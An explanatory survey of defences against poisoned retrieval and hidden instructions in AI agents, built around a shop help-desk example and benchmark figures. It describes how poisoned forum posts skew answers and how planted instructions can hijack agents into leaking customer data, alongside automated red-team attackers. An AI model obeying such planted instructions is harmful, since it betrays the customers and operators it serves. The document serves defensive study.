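RevPRAG and CEG-RAG both learn from known attacks. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that use a model's activations to detect malicious requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like their training data, but 15 to 99 percentage points lower on unfamiliar data. Detecting malicious requests is a different task from detecting false passages, but a poison detector could fail in the same way. Tan and colleagues suggest collecting new training data as new attacks emerge, but this helps only after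 someone has noticed the attack.

Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, tried to do without examples of poison. Levi had Llama 3.1 8B summarise sets of five passages and took three measurements for each summary:

- the activations of the model's last layer
- the embedding of the summary
- TokenSAR, a score for the model's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities of the words it produced

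For each question, up to ten clean sets established the normal range. Levi then replaced clean passages with PoisonedRAG passages, one after another, and applied Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers. For activations and embeddings, the test used the distance from the average of the clean sets.

At least one measurement was an outlier in 2,010 of 2,496 poisoned sets, so the method missed the other 19.5%. Every set it caught stood out on at least two of the three measurements. The summaries worked as well as answers to the attacked question, which helps because defenders rarely know which question an attacker has chosen.

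Levi calls the study preliminary, and it covers only 100 HotpotQA questions, one attack and one model. More importantly, Levi did not measure false positives. A detector that flagged four out of five sets at random would catch about as many of the poisoned ones, so the detection rate alone doesn't show that the method works. The method also needs several sets of passages on the same subject that are already known to be clean, and if the shop had those for refunds, its agent could answer from them.

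Levi suggests that poisoned documents make the model less certain. Ren and colleagues found the opposite when the model answered questions: poisoned answers had higher word probabilities and varied less over ten attempts. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so they may both be right. Levi's test would detect a shift in either direction, but a system that flagged only low-confidence answers would miss false answers given with high confidence.

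### Answering again without each passage

A more direct test is to remove a passage and see what happens to the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, use this leave-one-out test in a system unrelated to Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard. The model first answers from all the passages, then answers again without each one in turn. For passage i, the software calculates

sᵢ = cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i

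ΔHᵢ = uncertainty with all passages − uncertainty without passage i

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

The filter estimates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in each answer. A passage scores highly if removing it changes the answer a lot or makes the model more certain. In the main experiments, the filter discards the highest-scoring passage.

Suppose the agent retrieves the policy page, the FAQ entry, the terms of sale, the support worker's note and a forum post that falsely promises 90 days for the lamp question. Given all five, it wrongly answers yes, with an uncertainty of 0.80. The numbers in this example are invented to show the calculation.

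| Passage left out | Answer | s | Uncertainty | ΔH | Score A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page | Yes, within 90 days | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| FAQ entry | Yes, within 90 days | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Terms of sale | Yes, within 90 days | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Support note | Yes, within 90 days | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Forum post | No, only within 30 days | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

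The filter discards the forum post. The test has used six model calls instead of one. It doesn't need a seventh, because the model has already answered from the four remaining passages. With k passages, the total is k + 1 calls. On a company's own hardware, the repeat answers can run in parallel, which Kumar and colleagues estimate takes about as long as two ordinary answers.

Suppose the shop really has extended its refund period to 60 days but has updated only the policy page. The other four passages still give 30 days or don't mention a period. With all five passages, the agent correctly relies on the policy page and answers yes. Without that page, it answers no with more certainty, because nothing contradicts the old rule. The policy page could therefore get the same score of 0.65 as the false forum post, and the filter would discard it.

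Kumar and colleagues argue that the uncertainty term helps here, since removing poison should make the model more certain and removing a good passage should not. But this argument fails when a new fact contradicts old documents. If the other passages did not cover refund periods, removing the policy page would probably make the model less certain, so the uncertainty term would be zero. The change in the answer alone would still give a score of 0.40, easily the highest. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may flag a good passage containing a unique fact.

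Their main result is that no attack succeeded on Natural Questions with the filter on, but very few had succeeded without it. The reported rates imply at most 13 successful attacks per condition, out of 69 or 190 questions where a poisoned document was among the candidates. The researchers wrote their own poisoned documents and did not test PoisonedRAG. They also gave no false-positive rate, as Kumar and Sahaym later noted in a paper with the same first author. They did report that, in the worst case, the share of questions with the correct passage among the results fell from 31.8% to 27.4%, which means the filter discarded that passage about one time in seven.

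The test can also miss poison. If "90 days" appears in two forum posts, removing either one leaves the other, and the answer stays the same. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the test after each removal, but they have not measured how well this works. Removing two of five passages this way would take ten calls. The test can miss small changes in the answer too, because "within 90 days" and "within 30 days" may have very similar embeddings.

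TRACE, by contrast, looks for passages that support the same answer. The method, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses gradients to find the words that most influence the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks with five planted passages and had a false-positive rate of 13%. The false-positive rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three unpoisoned passages supported the right answer. A shop that repeats its refund period in several places could expect similar false alarms.

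### Access, cost and known attacks

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per question | Depends on known attacks? | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | Activations of the answering model | About 0.002 seconds | Yes, it learns from labelled answers | The answer |
| CEG-RAG | Activations of the reranker | A small detector, with no extra calls to the language model | Yes, it learns from labelled sets of passages | Individual passages |
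| Levi's outlier test | Activations and word probabilities, or just the model's text for the embedding measure | One summary, plus up to ten clean summaries for comparison | No, but it needs known clean passages | The set of passages |
| Leave-one-out test | The model's answers and word probabilities | Five extra calls for five passages | No | Individual passages |

If the shop gets its language model through an online service, it probably can't use RevPRAG, but it could run CEG-RAG on its own reranker. It could also use the leave-one-out test if the service provides word probabilities. Kumar and colleagues suggest saving that test for important or uncertain questions, so the shop might run it only when the agent is about to approve a refund. An employee could then read the flagged passage before anyone discards it, in case it is the new policy.

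## Can an answer stay correct when some retrieved documents are poisoned?

The filters and detectors described so far are meant to find poisoned documents, but they don't limit how much a missed one can affect the answer. Other defences limit how much any few passages can change the answer, on the assumption that some poisoned ones will reach the model. Some of these defences offer certified robustness, a proof that the answer stays acceptable as long as no more than a stated number of retrieved documents are poisoned. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a measured attack success rate covers only those that someone has tried.

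### Answering from each passage alone

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence with a proof of this kind. A standard RAG system puts all the passages into one prompt, so a single passage can influence every word of the answer and nobody can put a limit on the damage. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately. Two poisoned passages among ten, whatever they contain, can then corrupt at most two answers, and the other eight are unchanged.

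The software then has to combine the answers. Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but it would treat "30 days" and "Refunds end after 30 days" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues therefore offer two other methods. The first counts keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. The software extracts informative words and phrases, such as names and numbers, and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer adds nothing to its count.
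3. It keeps the words whose count reaches the threshold μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings.
4. The model answers the question again from the kept words alone, listed alphabetically, without seeing any passage.

The second method builds an answer token by token. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so each poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the software uses the token with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the token that the model predicts without any passages, which poison can't affect. This method keeps more detail in long answers, but it needs token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because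 it would have needed a separate request for every token.

### Ten passages, two of them poisoned

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp, and the help desk agent retrieves ten passages. Two are forum posts that give a false 90-day return period. Of the eight unpoisoned passages, six lead to the answer "30 days", one describes an old promotion and leads to "60 days", and one leads to "I don't know". The agent keeps a term only if it appears in at least three answers, the threshold when α is 0.3 and β is 3.

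| Case | Answers with "30" | Answers with "60" | Answers with "90" | Terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned posts, both claiming 90 days | 6 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Two poisoned posts, both claiming 60 days | 6 | 3 | 0 | 30 and 60 |
| Four poisoned posts, all claiming 90 days | 4 | 1 | 4 | 30 and 90 |

In the first case, "90" falls one short of the threshold, so the software drops it. Two posts can never insert a term that no honest answer contains. They can't remove "30" either, because the six honest answers don't depend on those posts.

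As the second case shows, two posts can still push a term over the threshold if the term already appears in an honest answer. The model then has to choose between 30 and 60.

In the third case, two more posts have displaced passages that state the 30-day rule. Both "30" and "90" pass the threshold, and the model receives only the two terms, without their counts. Raising the threshold to five would exclude "90", but also "30", which now appears in only four answers.

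The proof for the token method also fails when too many passages are poisoned. Suppose η is 0 and the eight honest passages give the token "30" a total probability of 5.5 and "60" a total of 1.0. Two poisoned passages cannot overcome this gap of 4.5. With four poisoned passages, the remaining six might give totals of 3.7 and 1.0. The attacker can add 4, which is more than the gap of 2.7, so the proof no longer holds.

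Xiang and colleagues' default for short answers, α = 0.2, would lower the threshold in this example to two, so two posts would be enough to insert "90".

### What the certificate promises

For a question with reference answer a, Xiang and colleagues call a defence τ-robust if

score(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that can result when an attacker plants up to k′ passages

For short questions, the score is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 if not. The attacker may know the whole system, write anything in the planted passages, and place them at any rank.

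An attacker could write infinitely many texts, but these can produce only a limited number of keyword lists. The certification software starts with the honest passages that would remain after the planted ones pushed out the lowest-ranked honest ones. It then works out which words the system will always keep ("30" in the lamp example with two poisoned posts), which it will never keep ("90"), and which the attacker can cause it to keep or drop ("60"). The model answers from every possible list, here one with "60" and one without, and the software certifies the question only if every answer is right.

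The table shows the percentage of correct answers Llama 2 7B gave to 100 questions from each dataset, using ten passages from Google Search for each question. RealtimeQA contains questions about news events. The poisoned and certified columns allow for one planted passage.

| Method | RealtimeQA: clean | Poisoned | Certified | Natural Questions: clean | Poisoned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
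| No defence | 61% | 9% | none | 57% | 33% | none |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 64% | 64% | 34% | 56% | 55% | 31% |
| RobustRAG, tokens | 61% | 60% | 31% | 53% | 51% | 36% |

RobustRAG lost little accuracy on clean data with this model, but the keyword method lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on RealtimeQA by nine percentage points. At most 15% of Xiang and colleagues' attacks succeeded against RobustRAG. However, *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) re-tested the keyword method on HotpotQA and found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 outputs.

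The certified figures are much lower than the measured ones because they are calculated for the worst possible attack. On RealtimeQA, the keyword method is certain to withstand any single planted passage on 34% of questions. It withstood the tested attack on many others, but a better attack might succeed on those.

Certification also requires the right answer and a clean set of passages, so it can't be used to verify live answers to customers. The shop could still run it in advance on common refund questions to see which ones a single false post might affect.

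These certificates assume that the attacker adds a passage. An attacker who edits an existing passage can do more harm by removing the best source. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, the keyword method's certified accuracy was 38% against one added passage and 28% against one edited passage.

### Keeping the documents that agree

In RobustRAG's keyword method, the model writes its final answer from a list of words, which loses detail. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the separate answers to choose documents, which the model then reads in full.

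The model again answers from each document alone, and the software discards any document that yields "I don't know". A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software links two documents in a graph if their answers contradict each other, then finds the largest set of documents with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set. With up to 20 documents, it can check every possible set in milliseconds. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

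In the lamp example with two false posts, the largest consistent set is the six passages that give 30 days. With four false posts, four passages give 30 days and four give 90, so the tie goes to the set containing the highest-ranked passage.

Shen and colleagues defend the use of rank by pointing out that search engines have fought manipulation of their results for over two decades. However, the researchers reordered Google's results with a reranker in their experiments, so the ranking they tested mainly reflected relevance. A forum post could therefore rank first at the shop, unless the shop ranked its sources by who controls them.

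ReliabilityRAG's guarantee covers which documents reach the model, not whether the model answers correctly. If the contradiction checker makes no errors and fewer than half the documents are poisoned, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest documents. This assumes that honest documents never contradict one another and that poisoned documents always contradict honest ones.

A second theorem allows for errors by the checker. If at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and errors are rare enough, the chance that any poisoned document enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. For eight honest documents, one choice of the theorem's parameters allows the checker to wrongly flag about 3% of honest pairs as contradictory and to miss about 23% of the contradictions between honest and poisoned answers. The proof also assumes that errors are independent, which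 is doubtful because a checker that misses a contradiction with one honest answer will probably miss it with a similar one. For small sets, Shen and colleagues rely on simulations, in which poisoned documents rarely entered the chosen set until more than about three of ten documents were poisoned.

They then tested one false document among ten, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. Results for the first two datasets are percentages of correct answers, and results for the biographies are quality scores out of 100.

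| Dataset | Method | Clean | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | No defence | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | No defence | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Biographies | No defence | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
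| | RobustRAG, keywords | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well on clean data as a system with no defence. Its advantage over RobustRAG was greatest for biographies, which run to several paragraphs and are hard to write from RobustRAG's list of keywords. On Natural Questions, the false document did little harm even without a defence, so there was less room for improvement.

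For longer lists, Shen and colleagues sample 20 pairs of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and look for the largest consistent set of pairs. They calculate that if poisoned documents carry a tenth of the sampling weight, there is at least a 97.9% chance that most of the pairs will be clean. In a test with 50 documents, however, the chosen material included a malicious document on 61% of questions when it ranked first, compared with 0.8% when it ranked last. Many of the other documents were irrelevant, and discarding them gave the top one more weight. An adaptive attack aimed at the contradiction check increased the 61% figure to 72% but did not reduce accuracy.

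### Choosing a stable combination

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of passages instead of answers. In the main tests, the software retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible combinations of three. It represents each combination by joining the embeddings of its passages, then looks for the combination at the centre of the tightest cluster that holds more than half of them. It averages that combination's three embeddings, giving more weight to those closest to the question. An open model receives this average in place of the text. For a model that accepts only text, a second model first turns the average into words.

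The method needs most combinations to be free of poison. With K passages, ε of them poisoned, and combinations of n, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

If one of eight passages is poisoned, 35 of the 56 possible combinations of three are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean, so the condition that a majority be clean fails. Clean combinations lose their majority long before half the passages are poisoned, because each poisoned passage affects every combination that contains it.

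When the condition holds, Tan and colleagues can bound the angle by which poison shifts the final embedding. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the bound averaged between 0.93 and 1.91 radians (53 to 109 degrees), depending on the model and dataset. Embeddings at right angles have a similarity of zero, so a bound this wide allows the meaning to change completely. Even a narrow bound might not stop poison from changing a refund period, because in Patil's tests a large change to a tax figure turned the passage's embedding by only about one degree.

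The proof has another gap. It assumes that clean and poisoned embeddings are clearly separate in order to show that the chosen combination is clean, but Tan and colleagues present the method as not requiring this separation. They acknowledge that without it, no distance-based method can guarantee a clean choice.

The measured results are better than the guarantee suggests. These are for Mistral 7B, with one PoisonedRAG passage among eight:

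| Method | Natural Questions: correct when clean | Correct when poisoned | Attack success | MS-MARCO: correct when clean | Correct when poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61% | 26% | 46% | 58% | 33% | 18% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 67% | 66% | 9% | 61% | 66% | 12% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 57% | 63% | 1% |

PRA-RAG had a lower attack success rate than RobustRAG but answered fewer questions correctly. In another test, with four poisoned passages among 20, the majority condition that PRA-RAG's proof depends on failed at every setting. Attacks still succeeded on at most 3% of questions, so the proof can't explain the low rate. PoisonedRAG texts probably have distinctive embeddings, which might make them easier to exclude than a plain false sentence in a forum post.

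### Questions that need several passages

Suppose one passage lists the customer's lamp as a clearance item, and another says that the shop doesn't refund clearance items. Neither answers her question alone, so RobustRAG may get two replies of "I don't know". ReliabilityRAG lets the model read several passages together at the end, but the software may already have discarded both of these.

Evidence on the size of this problem is mixed. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports that answering from each document separately and then voting markedly reduced clean performance on questions that need several steps. In Tan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, RobustRAG answered 57% of clean questions correctly with Mistral and 44% with Vicuna, compared with 55% for each model without a defence.

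Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones but did not test this. RobustRAG can also answer from small groups of passages. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed the token method's seven-point loss in accuracy on unpoisoned passages, but they also weakened the certificate, because one poisoned passage can corrupt the answer from its whole group.

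### The cost of extra model calls

With ten passages, RobustRAG's keyword method and ReliabilityRAG each call the language model up to 11 times. ReliabilityRAG also checks up to 45 pairs of answers for contradictions. The calls are short and most can run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the number of calls. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. Using Mistral 7B, answering took 0.61 seconds with ReliabilityRAG and 0.17 seconds without it.

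These times depend heavily on the implementation. RobustRAG's keyword method took under two seconds per short question in Xiang and colleagues' tests and about 26 seconds in Tan and colleagues' tests, both with Mistral 7B. PRA-RAG took about six seconds with eight passages, but 68 seconds with 16 on Natural Questions. Sampling 200 of the combinations cut the 68 seconds to 11.

A newer method, *RAGSentinel*, calls the main model only once. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) run a second, openly available model once for the question alone and once for each passage, then remove passages that shift its activations in an unusual direction. They prove that the remaining context is clean if poisoned passages are a minority and affect the activations in a clearly different way from unpoisoned ones. They do not claim that every false document meets the second condition.

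### More poison than the proof allows

Most of the certified results allow for one poisoned passage in ten. On multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was still above 50% with three poisoned passages, but no certificate holds when half the passages are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to get many websites into a search engine's top results. That argument is less reassuring for the shop, since one person can post on its forum many times, and the PoisonedRAG experiment used five planted passages per question.

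The proofs also count passages, not documents or authors. Because neighbouring chunks often overlap, one false sentence can corrupt two answers. Grouping passages by who can edit them might help, because all the forum posts together would then produce a single answer. RobustRAG's proof would still apply, but Xiang and colleagues group passages by rank and did not test grouping by editor. Asking several models to vote does not replace such grouping if they all read the same poisoned context. *TriShieldRAG* found that this kind of voting fails together with other checks on the retrieved set when the attacker adapts.

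Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of poisoned passages before RobustRAG runs. Controls on who can write to the corpus could do this.

### When few honest sources exist

A majority method can work only if clean passages containing the answer outnumber poisoned ones, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of the documents retrieved from Google contained the true answer, depending on the dataset. That is about two or three in every ten, which as few as two planted documents could match.

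RobustRAG's keyword threshold also falls when fewer passages provide an answer. If four clean passages and one poisoned passage answer the question, and the other five yield "I don't know", the threshold under the default settings is 0.2 × 5 = 1. An attacker can then use the single poisoned passage to add any word to the keyword list.

When answers conflict, *ShieldRAG* (2026) searches again for evidence about each one. For the lamp, it would run one search for support for 30 days and another for 90 days. This may find honest sources that the first search missed, but it could also find more planted posts.

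Repeating the refund period in several official documents helps RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which count every matching passage as support, but RAGDefender might remove such passages. If the shop updates only one copy, the repetition does harm because the outdated passages then outnumber the correct one.

Some questions have no single right answer, and legitimate sources disagree. ReliabilityRAG would then keep only the largest group of sources that agree with each other. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could present each well-supported view or ask the user to clarify the question.

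## What protects an agent from instructions hidden in retrieved text?

Voting can stop two false forum posts from changing the refund period an agent gives, because the accurate passages outnumber them. But a hidden instruction can do harm even if it appears in only one passage. If one forum post gets the help desk agent to email a customer's order history to a stranger, the other nine passages can't undo it.

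### Why a model may obey what it reads

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents, identifies this shared channel as the root of the problem. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers now avoid by sending commands separately from data, such as a customer's name, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers can put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model treats the text on either side differently only because it learned to in training.

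Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, studied agents that held a secret while reading web pages controlled by an attacker. Deleting the model's confidentiality rule raised the leak rate for the more effective attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase should have been much larger if the attacks worked by persuading the model to break the rule. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model confused data with instructions.

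*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on an agent's use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent gives a stranger's text the authority of the person it works for. Chu sorted the papers alone, so another reader might have found more than one cause.

An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it retrieves. A shop's policy page may include the instruction "pack the lamp in its original box", which the agent should pass on to the customer. The agent has to work out who each instruction is for and whether the writer had the authority to give it.

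A filter for false facts doesn't catch hidden instructions, because a command is neither true nor false. For example, a forum post could correctly give the refund period as 30 days and also contain a hidden instruction. RAGShield would not flag the number. ReliabilityRAG might count the post as part of the honest majority and then pass its full text, including the instruction, to the model. RobustRAG's keyword method would do better, because the model receives only a list of words when it writes the final answer. But the model still reads each passage in full at an earlier step, so it must not have access to tools during that step.

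### Marking retrieved text as data

The simplest protection is to tell the model which text came from outside. Spotlighting, a family of methods published in 2024, does this by putting markers around each retrieved passage, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding the whole passage in a form that ordinary instructions never take. In the model's instructions, the developer explains the marking and tells the model never to obey marked text. Inserting a character between words has an advantage over putting markers at the two ends, because it indicates the text's origin throughout.

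Spotlighting requires no training and works with a model the shop rents through an online service. But a weaker model may misread an encoded passage and give a worse answer.

Clues about a text's origin seem to help. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed fewer planted instructions when the page's structure was still visible. That structure was not designed as a defence, so deliberately marking retrieved text, as spotlighting does, might help more. But the model still reads the hostile text, and the defence depends on the model ignoring it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore classes spotlighting as a heuristic, in contrast to designs that keep hostile text away from the part of the system that chooses actions.

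### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and retrieved text has no authority of its own. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Training includes examples where these levels conflict, and rewards the model for following the higher one.

OpenAI now generates many of these conflicts automatically by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as a successful injection, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could succeed by refusing to read anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find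 new attacks, which then become training material.

OpenAI reports that in scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red, an automated attacker, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. A model that holds up against human testers may therefore still be vulnerable to an automated attacker.

Models have been less reliable at resisting instructions in retrieved content (indirect attacks) than at resisting a user who tries to override the developer (direct attacks). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the indirect rate fell to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra.

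These are OpenAI's own tests, and they use attacks from GPT-Red, the kind of attacker that Astra trained against. Another test in the system card is closer to the shop's forum. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but the improvement between the two models is large.

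### Scanning retrieved text

A third protection is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that reads each retrieved text before the main model does. It estimates how likely the text is to contain instructions aimed at an AI system, and the software blocks or flags anything above a threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds two warning signs, unexpected encodings and data that doesn't fit its source's usual format. Instead of blocking a text, a system can pass it through a sanitiser, which rewrites it without the instructions.

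Real injections are rare, so even an accurate classifier may produce mostly false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 100,000. At that rate, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,000 clean pages for every injected one. That is tolerable if the agent just skips each flagged page and reads the next result. It is less tolerable if a person has to review every flag, or if the agent needs the skipped page, such as a refund policy, to answer the question.

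Anthropic's 2025 figures for its browser agent, now of historical interest, show how much the quality of safeguards around a model matters. An automated attacker with 100 attempts per test environment succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. Anthropic reported that its older safeguards lowered this rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The safeguards were tested together, so the figures don't show how well a classifier would work alone.

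Testers who adapted their attacks to the defence have often got past filters and prompt-based defences. Rahman and Kim's attacks also succeeded 32.5% of the time against a published training-based defence and 38.8% against a defence that puts data in a separate channel.

### Separating planning from reading

Marking, training and scanning are all meant to make the model less likely to obey hidden instructions. A fourth approach limits the harm if the model does obey them. In an early version, the "Dual LLM" pattern, one model decides what to do and another reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed the approach further in 2025 with a design called CaMeL.

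Suppose an employee at the shop asks an agent to summarise the refund policy and email the summary to Priya Nair in accounts. A system built on CaMeL's principles would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It fixes the steps: search for the refund policy, summarise the results, look up Priya Nair's address in the staff directory, and send her the summary.
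2. The software runs the search. The planning model never sees the passages it returns.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the passages and writes the summary.
4. The software attaches a label to each piece of data. The summary's label records which documents it came from, and the address's label records that it came from the staff directory.
5. Before the email goes out, the software checks the labels against rules about which data may go where.

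Suppose one of the passages is a forum post with a hidden instruction to send customer records to an outside address. The reading model may well try to follow the instruction. But it can't open the customer records or send an email, and the plan contains no step that would do either, so at worst it writes a strange summary.

The fixed plan is not enough by itself. *SPA* distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change what the agent does, from attacks on data flow, which change the values it uses. If the employee had asked the agent to email the summary to "whoever the policy page names as its owner", the address would come from a retrieved page. Someone who had edited that page could receive the email without planting any instruction, even though the agent followed the plan exactly. The labels are meant to let the software detect that the address came from a page many people can edit,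 so that it can refuse to send the email or ask the employee first.

The labels are based on information-flow control, a much older field of computer security. Its classical methods label a system's inputs as secret or public and prove that nothing secret can influence what an outsider sees. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites foundational 1976 work on such labels. An agent also needs labels for trustworthiness, because a public forum post contains no secrets but shouldn't determine who receives an email.

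*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a design in which the plan is again fixed in advance, but the working model reads the untrusted text itself. A monitor outside the model checks each tool call and blocks any that isn't allowed. If the model followed a hidden instruction to send customer records, the monitor would block the call.

Separation does not fully protect the planning model, which usually reads the names and descriptions of its tools. *SPA* points out that a tool supplied by an attacker could therefore influence the plan. Separation also doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate. If the forum post gives a false refund period of 90 days, the reading model may repeat it, and Priya Nair will receive a false policy even though the system worked as designed. If the software shows her the label, she can at least see that a forum post was among the sources.

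The design also rules out some useful work. An employee may ask the agent to read a supplier's email and do what the supplier asks, or to follow the steps in a returns manual. The planning model can't write those steps in advance because they are in text it isn't allowed to read. The system must refuse, ask the employee to approve each step, or let the text influence the plan and lose some of the protection. Strict rules about labels will also sometimes block an email that the employee wanted to send.

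An agent that refused every request would get a perfect security score without completing any tasks, so a test of a defence against hidden instructions should count completed tasks as well as successful attacks. AgentDojo, a test environment published in 2024, was an early example of a test that counts both. It gives an agent ordinary office tasks, plants instructions in the data that the agent's tools return, and records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

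### How often attacks on leading models succeed

The best public figures for current models come from Gray Swan, a security company that works with AI laboratories and government institutes. In March 2026 it published the results of a public competition to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. The competition paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI security institutes, so the results are not fully independent of the companies whose models it tested.

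Gray Swan also turns attacks like these into benchmarks that laboratories use to test new models. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds in a scenario. The OpenAI figures come from the Astra system card. The Anthropic figures come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, as reported by The Decoder and the Japanese site TechFeed.

| Model | Attacks in the benchmark | One attempt | 15 attempts |
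|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,130 | | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The table shows rapid progress at both companies. However, they used different sets of attacks, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, did even better on the external benchmark, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

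The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In older figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. The difference is probably because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios, while attacks succeed quickly in others. An agent with a low average attack success rate can therefore still be easy to hijack on a few tasks.

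Attackers often get many attempts. A stranger can post on the shop's forum every day, and each customer whose question retrieves one of the posts gives the attacker another try. The success rate for a single attempt is more relevant to an attacker who can send only one email and never learns what happened to it.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

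Opus 5 did much better as a browser agent, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. This doesn't establish that Anthropic has solved the problem for browsers, as The Decoder suggested it might have. If the scenarios were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers choose their targets instead of sampling them at random.

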